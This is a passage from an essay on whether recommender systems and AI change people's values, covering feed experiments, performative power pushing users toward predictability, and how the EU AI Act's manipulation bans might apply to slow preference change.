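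In a more recent experiment, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight their feeds should give to values such as caring, achievement and novelty. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes how they used a language model to identify these values in posts, then reordered each person's own feed by the chosen weights. The new order was almost unrelated to the original one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of posts the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely, averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on only about 53% of pairs. This result shows that engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose for their feeds, but it doesn't show that the original feeds had changed anyone's values.

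To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to vary the feed and follow its users over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on which party they identified with, or on how warmly they felt towards one party compared with the other.

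Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in the chronological feed after the switch. The two groups had also used different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.

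If this explanation is right, turning the algorithm off for a few weeks wouldn't show a user how much it has influenced her. She would notice no change in her opinions and might conclude that they had been her own all along. The chronological feed would also be a poor record of what she would have seen without the algorithm, as Milli and colleagues point out about their own comparison.

None of these studies followed the same people's values over months. The X experiment had the longest follow-up, at seven weeks, and measured political attitudes. Longer studies are difficult partly because participants drop out. About 18% of the 6,043 people who completed the X experiment's first survey didn't complete the second. If 18% of the remaining participants left every seven weeks, about 5% would remain after two years, although dropout usually slows after the first round.

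A useful study could randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots, ask them every few months what they would give up for the things they care about, and later show them their old answers.

### How prediction can become steering

A feed could change people's values without anyone choosing the direction. Ammann explains how this could happen using performative power, a concept Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022. A firm has performative power to the extent that its algorithms can change how its users behave. A firm with little of it can only predict users from their past behaviour, while a firm with a lot can also improve its predictions by making users easier to predict.

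Suppose a man orders a burger on 60% of evenings and something else on the rest. A delivery app that always predicts a burger is right 60% of the time. If the app keeps putting burgers at the top of the screen until he orders them on 95% of evenings, the same prediction is right 95% of the time, although the app has learned nothing new about him.

The app can narrow his tastes without its engineers wanting it to. Suppose they release an update every month, and each one moves users' tastes by one point, at random, towards either more variety or less. After 36 updates, users' tastes will typically be about six points from where they began, in either direction. Suppose instead that every month the engineers test one version that moves tastes towards more variety and one that moves them towards less, and keep whichever predicts orders more accurately, looking at nothing else. If less variety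 makes orders easier to predict, users' tastes will move 36 points towards less variety.

Ammann argues that firms can profit when users are predictable, for example by selling advertising, and that this incentive tends to make people's values simpler, more alike or more polarised. She considers such changes illegitimate because users have no meaningful part in directing them and lose some of their ability to correct course. She is undecided, however, about whether Finley's new love of jazz is legitimate.

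A commenter disputed the claim that these systems generally make people more predictable. Most recommenders pick whatever they predict a user will click on next, and clickbait can get that click while making the user's later behaviour harder to predict. A system that plans further ahead might even favour changeable users, if everything they switched between were profitable. Ammann accepted that the pressure towards predictability also depends on how firms make money. The commenter added that even a well-meaning firm would have to specify which changes in users are legitimate, the same difficulty that arose in the models of changing rewards.

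Ammann also cites research which found that recommenders favour items that are already popular, making their recommendations less diverse. This is evidence about what people see, but someone who watches the same videos as everybody else may not have changed what they care about.

Researchers could get better evidence by freezing a prediction program and testing it on the same people for several years. If the program grew more accurate for users of a recommender but not for a randomly chosen group without one, the recommender would have made its users more predictable. Researchers could then offer both groups an unranked list, or observe their choices elsewhere, to check whether the users' tastes had narrowed or they were just picking whatever was at the top of the screen. To find out why, they could check whether the versions of the recommender that the firm kept were the ones that narrowed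 people's choices.

Becoming more predictable isn't always a loss. Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, is easier to buy presents for than he was when he didn't know what he liked. We would still need to ask whether he could lose interest in jazz if he found something better.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Under that version, the ban covers a system that meets all of these conditions:

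- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to other people.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. The final Act keeps the core of both bans, which have applied since February 2025. The European Commission has published guidelines on them, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

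Franklin and colleagues object that the ban protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could distort what someone wants now but affect what she does only years later, when it would be hard to connect the two. They propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences.

Slow influence that people accept would probably be hard to bring under the ban, even though the conditions don't require influence to be fast and an unintended effect on behaviour can be enough. Suppose an AI system had planned Helen's twenty years for the drug company, using only true advertisements. The company's lawyers could say that she made an informed decision about each restful evening and might well have made the same one anyway. A regulator would have to argue that the system had impaired her ability to decide about the whole course, although she never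 made a decision about the course as a whole. If nobody had planned the course and the system had only learned which advertisements worked, the regulator would also struggle to show that its techniques were purposefully manipulative.

The regulator might do better with the broad definition of subliminal techniques that Franklin and colleagues favour. It covers influence when the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on how she decides and forms her values. Helen could see every advertisement and still be unaware of these effects, as could the people in the writing experiments who denied that a biased assistant had affected them. But so could many people whose tastes have changed through ordinary advertising, so the requirement of significant harm would have to be the main limit on the ban.

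If the ban were extended to preferences, nobody would have to wait for Helen's behaviour to change, but a court would still have to decide whether the system had distorted her preferences or only changed them. It couldn't rely on Helen at fifty to complain of harm, since she is content. Her children might have a better case, because the ban also covers harm to other people.
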